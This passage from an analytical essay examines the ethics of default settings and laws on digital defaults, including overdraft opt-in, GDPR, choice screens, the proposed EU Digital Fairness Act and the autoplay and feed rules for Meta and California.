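Hardly any of this evidence concerns a default that makes money for whoever sets it. The closest case in Michaelsen's review is an experiment by Mary Steffel and colleagues, in which people imagined choosing features for an apartment. Disclosure reduced how often they chose luxury features but not environmentally friendly ones. One hypothetical experiment is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the idea that people accept a disclosed default if they share its purpose. People might therefore respond less favorably to the message "The next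 episode starts automatically because people then watch more" than to the messages about climate funds.

These results remove one excuse for secrecy, since a well-meaning planner apparently loses little by being open. But they don't show that disclosure makes a default acceptable. If a warning doesn't change behaviour, people may approve of the default, may not have understood the warning, or may have understood it but not got around to switching.

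### Which defaults the public accepts

The 2025 meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues cites surveys in which a solid majority of Europeans and Americans supported nudges. In one survey, published in 2016, Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein described 15 nudges to people in six European countries. Majorities supported most of them, including defaults for green electricity, but opposed a default under which taxpayers would give money to the Red Cross unless they objected. People seem to accept defaults whose aims they share, but not ones that take their money without their explicit consent.

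People also tend to prefer open methods to hidden ones. Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers found more support for telling employees about the benefits of a basic medical plan than for enrolling them in it by default. Michaelsen points out that such comparisons can't isolate how much people value openness, because giving information and enrolling people differ in other ways. A fairer test would describe the same default with and without a disclosure.

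When people face a default themselves, being told about it has little consistent effect on how free or satisfied they feel. But in two of the experiments Michaelsen reviews, people thought worse of whoever had set the default when they learned about it only afterwards. This gives companies a practical reason to explain autoplay to viewers before they learn about it elsewhere.

Public approval can give a government some authority to set a default, and it can show that most people don't find the method offensive. But the people surveyed may not know the default's effects, so their approval doesn't establish that it benefits those who keep it. Majority approval also doesn't amount to consent by everyone else. Bovens concludes that an elected "nanny-state" government may nudge the minority who voted against it only if they are able to spot each nudge.

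People may approve of a default partly because they are used to it. Lemken argues that years with one default can shape people's tastes, so a survey may understate how much they would like the alternative. If so, the reservations that most viewers in the Netflix trial had about autoplay are stronger evidence of their preferences than approval would have been, because they were used to autoplay. The group was too small, though, to represent all viewers.

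### When the setter profits

Sunstein and Thaler call a policy paternalistic if it tries to make the people it influences better off. A default meant to increase viewing or advertising revenue isn't paternalistic by this definition, so their defence of paternalism doesn't justify it. A company can still say that some default was unavoidable and that people could leave, but it needs separate evidence that the default serves its users.

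Sunstein and Thaler expect competition to limit a cafeteria director's choices somewhat, because a cafeteria with terrible food loses customers. They also admit that competition can leave the director a lot of freedom. The invented app in the previous section had a lot of freedom too, because its harmful default drove away only one user in a thousand.

Profit also affects whether users can sensibly trust a default. Friedman, in *Libertarian Paternalism*, argues that an employee who doesn't know which option is better can reasonably follow the default if the employer chose it to suit employees. The employee loses that reason once a government chooses the default to steer employees. Friedman is writing about officials, but the argument applies equally to a company that earns more when people keep the default.

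A default can be acceptable even if the company profits from it. Most people who have Google as their default prefer it, and autoplay benefits both Netflix and a viewer who enjoys three episodes in a row. One useful test is whether the company would set the same default if it earned nothing from it. The answer is rarely public, but a company that says it would can make this more believable by measuring what users want and publishing the result.

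Bovens thinks that commercial nudging can strengthen the case for public nudging, as do Smith and colleagues. A government that wants to reduce obesity may fail if food companies can use nudges and the government can't. This argument supports changing a harmful commercial default more than adding another nudge on top of it. Lemken notes that requiring an active choice would be easier to defend than reversing the default.

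No single test separates a default from deceptive design, but legislators who ban deceptive design still have to distinguish the two. Lemken would class interfaces that hide options behind a series of preselections as deceptive, because they undermine freedom of choice. Intent is a poor test by itself, since users can't see it and a programmer's mistake can mislead them just as badly.

A better test is whether an ordinary user would understand what the setting does and be able to change it. An autoplay countdown with a clear "stop" button and a working switch in the television menu would pass. Putting the switch only on a website that television viewers seldom visit would obstruct them, though not exactly deceive them. A switch that showed "off" and then turned itself back on after an update would deceive them, whatever the cause. Even the version that passes could be a low-value setting,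 because an honest default can still suit most users badly.

### Criteria a designer can use

Lemken's review and the 2013 article by Smith and colleagues lead to similar practical advice. The table applies it to autoplay.

| Criterion | What it asks | Autoplay on by default |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Can people see the default and learn its purpose? | The countdown is visible, but its purpose is not stated |
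| Easy exit | Can everyone leave quickly and at no cost? | Easy for one episode, harder for good |
| Fit with preferences | Would most people who keep it choose it? | Unclear, since viewers in the trial were divided |
| Active choice | Do people differ, and can they judge for themselves? | Yes, so a single question would be reasonable |
| Personalisation | Could different people get different defaults? | Yes, but some versions need viewing data |

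These criteria can conflict. In an experiment with an imitation government website, 46 percent of people chose an electronic identity card when nothing was preselected. The share was about three quarters when the site either preselected the card or told people that 77 percent had chosen it, and 87 percent when it did both. Lemken recommends such combinations because they make a default more effective and, in his view, raise no further ethical concerns. That seems too generous, because if the 46 percent reflects what people wanted, the combined version gave roughly 40 in every 100 people a card they would not otherwise have chosen.

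Active choice usually changes people's decisions less than an opt-out default does. On one bus company's website, 17.7 percent of customers paid to offset their carbon emissions when they could ignore the box, and 26.5 percent did when they had to answer yes or no. A planner who only wants more offsets might be disappointed with active choice, but the second figure is better evidence of what customers are willing to pay for. But when a subject is confusing or highly technical, an active choice may leave people worse off than a good default.

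A rule that a default should fit most people's preferences allows one that suits 60 percent of the people who keep it and seriously harms the rest. Personalised defaults can reduce this problem. In one experiment on retirement investments, 60 percent of people given a default matched to their age kept it, compared with 42 percent of those given a general one.

Making a default stickier helps only if the guess behind it is right. In a similar experiment, the options included socially responsible funds, but neither default was one of them. When people had to make an active choice, 12.1 percent picked such a fund. The general default reduced this share to 6.5 percent, and the default matched to age reduced it to 4.4 percent.

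Personalising a default also requires information about the person, which she may not want to give. How much it requires depends on the method. The simplest kind, which Goldstein and colleagues call a persistent default, repeats what someone chose last time. A streaming service could save a viewer's choice to turn autoplay off and apply it on all her devices, using no other data. It could also study her viewing history and stop autoplay at her usual bedtime. That might suit her better, but the company would have to keep a record of when she sleeps.

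## Laws and settlements that change digital defaults, and what followed

A government can order a company to change a default, but the company usually still designs the screen where people switch away from it. Before most of the digital rules existed, American banks had shown how much a company can do with control over that screen.

### Overdraft cover on bank cards

When a customer pays by card without enough money in her account, the bank can decline the payment or lend her the difference and charge a fee. Until 2010, many American banks lent the money by default. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, found in 2014 that the typical fee was $34, most of the card payments behind these fees were for $24 or less, and most customers repaid the money within three days. Paying $34 to borrow $24 for three days is equivalent to a yearly interest rate of about 17,000 percent.

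In the summer of 2010, a Federal Reserve rule made overdraft cover opt-in for cash withdrawals and one-off card payments. If a customer did nothing, the bank could no longer charge her a fee for these overdrafts. Her card would normally be declined, at no cost.

*When Nudges Fail* (2013), by the legal scholar Lauren Willis, describes how banks responded when customers had to opt in to keep overdraft cover. The banks wrote to customers, phoned them, and asked them at cash machines and in branches whether they wanted to keep it. They presented the cover as a protection that customers were about to lose, and made opting in very easy. The usual reasons for keeping a default then became reasons to leave it, because opting in took almost no effort, the bank recommended it, and loss aversion favoured the cover that people already had.

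Some customers opted in because they misunderstood the offer. The Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against such fees, surveyed people who had opted in. In its 2011 results, 60 percent said an important reason was to avoid a fee for a declined card, although banks did not charge one.

Most customers kept the new default. At the large banks that the Bureau studied in 2013, fewer than a quarter of new customers had opted in. The share was about 45 percent among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the six months before the rule, the group that had been paying the most. Some of them may have valued the credit, so opting in was not necessarily a mistake.

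Opt-in rates also differed widely among banks. The Bureau sued one bank, TCF, in 2017, alleging that about two thirds of its customers had opted in because staff made the question look like a required part of opening an account. TCF settled the next year and agreed to repay customers $25 million.

Willis compares this rule with automatic pension enrolment, where the employer has little reason to talk staff out of the plan. She concludes that a protective default is likely to fail if a company wants people to opt out and can contact them, especially if the choice is confusing and people have no firm preference. It is even easier for the company to get people to opt out if it controls how they do so.

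A bank can overcome a default just by repeatedly asking customers to change it. Suppose a customer has a 5 percent chance of agreeing each time her bank asks. After 20 requests, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The bank stops asking once she says yes, so a single yes overrides all her earlier refusals. If she then pays ten fees a year, the bank gains $340, which would cover the cost of many phone calls.

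### Data protection by default

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires protective defaults for almost every digital service. Under Article 25, a company must by default process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose, and must not make someone's data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless that person takes some action.

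A regulator can check the second requirement by opening a new account and looking at its settings. In September 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly because the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 had been public by default in 2020.

The first requirement is harder to enforce because the company defines the purpose. A video service can argue that it needs a viewing history to recommend videos. Where the law requires consent, the company can ask for it, and it usually designs the consent banner itself. All the conditions that weakened the overdraft rule are then present. In the banner experiments described earlier, hiding or showing a button greatly changed how many people refused.

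Article 25 also does little about features that hold people's attention, since autoplay can work with hardly any personal data. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines go further for children. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, they include turning off autoplay, push notifications, read receipts and "streaks" (counts of consecutive days of use, which reset after a missed day) by default. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate what the Commission expects from platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms.

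### Browser and search choice screens

A law can instead remove the default and require a choice. In 2009, Microsoft agreed to show European Windows users a screen offering several browsers. The screen was missing from one version of Windows from May 2011 to July 2012, and some 15 million people did not see it. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and the European Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. The length of the lapse suggests that regulators should check such screens themselves.

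Google's search choice screens provide better evidence of effects. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (2025), by Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo, compares what happened after competition authorities in the European Economic Area (EEA), Russia and Turkey acted against Google's default position on Android phones. Google's share of searches fell by less than 1 percentage point in the EEA and by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey.

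The three cases differed in both the remedy and the competition Google faced. Russians already knew Yandex, a strong local search engine that also operated in Turkey, but Europe had no comparable rival. Until September 2021, most of the other search engines on Europe's choice screen had to bid for their places. The screen also appeared only when someone set up a new phone. Three cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. The European result fits the American search experiment, where simply asking Google users to choose also had little effect.

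A choice screen can work even if market shares change only a little, since most people may prefer Google, but a competition authority that wants stronger rivals will be disappointed.

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required choice screens for browsers on iPhones, and for browsers and search engines on Android phones. Several small browser makers reported a jump in downloads soon afterwards. Most started from low numbers, so even a large percentage increase could leave them with a small share of the market. Downloads also don't show whether people kept using the new browser.

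### The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would deal with autoplay directly. The act, a single regulation for the whole EU, would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices that each member state had written into its own law. It would cover any business that sells to EU consumers, wherever the business is based.

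Article 17 would require services to let people turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that a company could reasonably expect to encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). These features include autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI, and the Commission could add more without a new law. The rule would be opt-out, so the features could stay on until the user turned them off.

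Other parts of the proposal would change defaults. In games aimed at children or known to be popular with them, virtual currencies would be off for minors until a parent approved them. A free trial could no longer become a paid subscription unless the customer actively agreed. This rule would prohibit the automatically renewing offer in the European newspaper experiment.

In early 2025, the European Commission was considering, among other measures, turning attention-holding features off by default for everyone, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Domínguez de Olazábal works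 for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group that wants the off-by-default rule.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave a similar reason in public. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports her view that such features can harm adults too, but that many adults like them. Her example was streaks in apps for exercise or language learning. She wanted people to have the choice, and said the switch must be "very visible".

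The argument about business models is weaker than it looks. If most adults want autoplay and would turn it back on, companies would lose little from an "off" default. They would lose a lot only if many people left it off, some because they prefer it that way and others because they miss autoplay but never find the setting.

That second group is the best reason for the Commission's caution. They would be like the Google users left with Bing in the search simulation, though they would lose less. But a later choice screen removed nearly all of those users' loss, and a streaming service could also ask its viewers to choose. An "off" default followed by one clear question would serve Virkkunen's language learners about as well as an "on" default, and would better serve people who never open the settings.

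Members of the European Parliament have made related objections. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, wants the features off by default and says that users should not bear the responsibility. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears a new "stupid cookie banner" that makes people accept or refuse a list of features whenever they open an app. She also pointed out that technology companies had asked for an opt-out rule. The Commission could have reached the same conclusion for its own reasons, so the companies' request doesn't prove that lobbying decided the matter.

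The comparison with cookie banners applies to any system that asks too often, including an opt-in one. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposes a basic mode with these features off. People could turn them on by explicit choice and off again with a single visible control. Companies would still have a reason to keep asking people to turn them on. One setting on the phone or in the browser that applied to every app would avoid most of these repeated requests.

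The Commission's own consultation gives the critics some support. Among respondents who favoured EU action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted such features to require opt-in. The figure leaves out respondents who opposed action, and people who answer a consultation are not a random sample of Europeans. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72 percent of all respondents wanted new binding rules. If those were the same people who favoured action on addictive design, about 42 percent of all respondents wanted opt-in.

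The proposal partly addresses the overdraft problem. Its list of ten banned deceptive practices includes repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) add in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new digital rules. A service could not keep nagging a viewer to turn autoplay back on. Under an opt-out rule, however, this protects only people who have already turned autoplay off. The ban would do more good alongside an "off" default, because companies would have a much stronger reason to undermine that default.

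Sibony and colleagues also welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law deals mainly with practices that distort such decisions, and the clarification makes the law easier to apply when someone watches another episode on a subscription she already pays for, since she buys nothing new. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features might be unlawful even if users can turn them off, and worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence.

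ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, objects to the whole category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television. It is right that longer use does not prove addiction, and the Netflix trial measured viewing time without diagnosing anyone. But a default can serve people badly without making them ill, and under a consumer law it is enough to show that a feature leads people to do things they would not otherwise choose. The definition is a bigger problem, because regulators will have to decide how much use is excessive, and viewers disagree about that.

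Supporters cite large estimates of the harm to consumers. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reports an official estimate that problematic digital practices cost consumers €10.3 billion a year. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the impact assessment's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time. Both estimates also cover practices such as subscription traps, so neither isolates the value of the off switch.

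The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the law would apply 12 months after entering into force, and that the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. As of 12 November, neither the Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position on it.

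A separate proposal from September 2026, the KIDS Act, would ban such features for children instead of giving them a switch. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The European Parliament had earlier called for a ban on engagement-based recommendations and the most harmful addictive practices for minors, in a non-binding text described in the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*.

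### The EU's findings on Facebook and Instagram

On 10 July 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings that the design of Facebook and Instagram was addictive and breached the Digital Services Act. It told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, according to *EU*, a news report on the findings (Stanciuc, 2026). This went further than the off switch the Commission proposed for everyone four months later. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue.

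These findings are an accusation that Meta can respond to before the Commission decides. They don't establish that autoplay is illegal on Meta's services or anywhere else.

The two positions can be reconciled. The Digital Services Act places special duties on the largest platforms, and the Commission had investigated Facebook and Instagram. The Digital Fairness Act would apply to every business, including a small language app whose users like their streaks. Even so, the findings weaken the claim that an "off" default would disrupt consumers too much, because those two platforms have more European users than almost any other service.

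### Meta's settlement with the American states

Six weeks later, on 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to change some defaults in the United States as part of a child-safety settlement with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that Meta will pay up to about $17 billion and change its products for teenagers, without admitting wrongdoing.

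Meta will turn autoplay off by default for teenagers. It will also limit notifications at night and during school hours, introduce time limits and warnings, check ages more strictly and accept some independent oversight. The effect of the time limits will depend heavily on how strict they are in practice, since TikTok's limit for teenagers was easy to dismiss and barely reduced their use of the app.

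The settlement requires Meta to offer a home feed that is not personalised, but only as an option, so the ranked feed remains the default. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls this a "major missed opportunity", because few people change their default settings and the feed was central to the case. The requirement also applies only to the home feed.

Meta had a commercial reason to resist a stronger term, since a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on its services in the 2020 election experiment. The states would have risked a constitutional dispute over ranking if they had sought the change in court. Autoplay was easier to give up because turning it off leaves the selection and order of posts unchanged.

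A chronological feed may also be the wrong default. Rosenblat says users dislike it and it may not give them more control or better content. In the 2020 experiment, it also showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. Rosenblat would have preferred to let people build a feed from subjects and accounts they explicitly select. Keeping the ranked feed as the default can therefore be a mistake even if the chronological one is a poor replacement.

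### California's law on feeds and autoplay

California went beyond changing defaults on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1709, which prohibits platforms from giving autoplay or an "addictive feed" to anyone under 16. Rijo (2026) explains in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds* that a feed counts as addictive if it uses information about the person or her device to select or rank users' posts. The law exempts private messages, content that the user has explicitly requested, and search results that are not persistently tied to the user.

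A 15-year-old can't turn these features back on, so the law doesn't rely on inertia. It avoids the overdraft problem because Meta or TikTok gains nothing by persuading her to agree. But it also ignores the preferences of teenagers who would be better off with a ranked feed.

The maximum penalty for each child affected is $50,000 for a knowing breach of the law and $25,000 for a negligent one. Suppose a ranked feed earns a platform an extra $20 a year from each 15-year-old. At the maximum penalty for a knowing breach, showing the feed to one of them for a year would be profitable only if the chance of being penalised were below 1 in 2,500. Courts must consider the platform's size and its efforts to comply, so actual penalties may be much lower. Only the state attorney general or a local prosecutor can sue.

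A platform may keep accounts for under-16s if it removes the prohibited features. Otherwise, it must delete the accounts. The penalties are so large that a cautious company might delete accounts or treat adults of uncertain age as children. The law also relies on a separate age-checking law that had not taken effect when Newsom signed this one.

Earlier state laws allowed more choice. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that allow minors to have an addictive feed if a parent consents. The consent requirement makes the non-addictive feed harder to leave than an ordinary default, as it does with the settings for younger teenagers on Instagram.

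### Free speech, age checks and people who like the ranked feed

Technology companies argue in American courts that choosing and ordering posts is a form of speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of articles. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely accepted this argument for feeds that apply a platform's own rules about content. It left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. In September 2025, a federal appeals court allowed California to enforce most of its 2024 law, but the dispute continued. Jackson writes that challenges to comparable state laws have had mixed results.

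The objection that the state is interfering with how a company presents posts applies less strongly to a required default than to a ban. If a platform must start users on a chronological feed but may offer its ranked one, every user can still choose the ranked feed. The objection still has some force, because the state is deciding which feed users see first. A rule on autoplay is easier to defend because it determines when a video starts and leaves the choice of videos to the platform.

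Critics of the Meta settlement complain that the states obtained changes that courts would have struck down. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks Meta's agreement largely closes the constitutional questions for the settlement itself, but she doubts that users who lose access to content can challenge the settlement. Meta's consent is a good answer to the claim that the states violated its rights, but it doesn't address objections from teenagers, who had no say in the agreement.

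Ruane also expects the age checks to lead Meta to collect more data about all its users, because it can't identify the minors without checking the adults. EDRi makes the same objection to European rules that protect only minors. A protective default for everyone would need no age check and would also reach children who give a false age, while adults who wanted autoplay could turn it on. This is a strong practical argument for a universal default, which the Commission rejected. Such a default would not be enough where rules forbid children to change the setting, because the company would still need to know who is a child.

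Many people like ranked feeds and autoplay. If they are the majority, an "off" default slightly inconveniences many people to help fewer people who may gain more. The size of the inconvenience depends on how easy the feature is to turn back on. With one visible button, it would take an adult a few seconds, but she could go without the feature for years if the setting were available only on a website, as Netflix's was.

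### What would show whether the rules work

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for overdraft cover | In force since 2010; partly effective | Fees paid by the heaviest overdrafters, and whether those who opted in understood the offer |
| Data protection by default | In force since 2018 | Audits of new accounts, and how much data companies hold on people who never changed a setting |
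| Choice screens | In force in the EU; small effect on search there | Whether people still use what they chose months later, and what they choose after trying a rival |
| Off switch in the Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Share of users who know about the switch, use it and leave it off |
| EU demand that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default | Preliminary finding | Share who turn them back on, and how often Meta asks them to |
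| Meta's settlement | Agreed; effects untested | Teenagers' total screen time and sleep, as well as time on Instagram |
| California's ban for under-16s | Signed; untested | Time on all apps, deleted accounts and false ages |

Low use of the off switch would not show that people like autoplay. A company could test this by asking a random sample of users whether they want autoplay, in a plain question with neither answer preselected. If 5 percent of all users turn autoplay off but 40 percent of the sample do when asked, many people who do not want autoplay are not using the switch.

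Time spent on a single app can also be a misleading measure. If Instagram stops playing videos automatically and teenagers move to TikTok, they will spend less time on Instagram but just as much on social media overall. This is a real possibility because the settlement binds only Meta. California's law also covers rival platforms, but a 15-year-old can claim to be 17.

Some of the rules allow useful comparisons, such as between Californians just under 16 and those just over. The two groups are alike in most other ways, although the 2024 law also restricts feeds for the older group. The EU could require large platforms to introduce a new default in randomly chosen regions first, much as Britain gave small employers different starting dates for pension enrolment. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study certain risks. American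 researchers have no comparable general right, so the evidence on Meta's new teen defaults may depend on what the company and its overseers publish.
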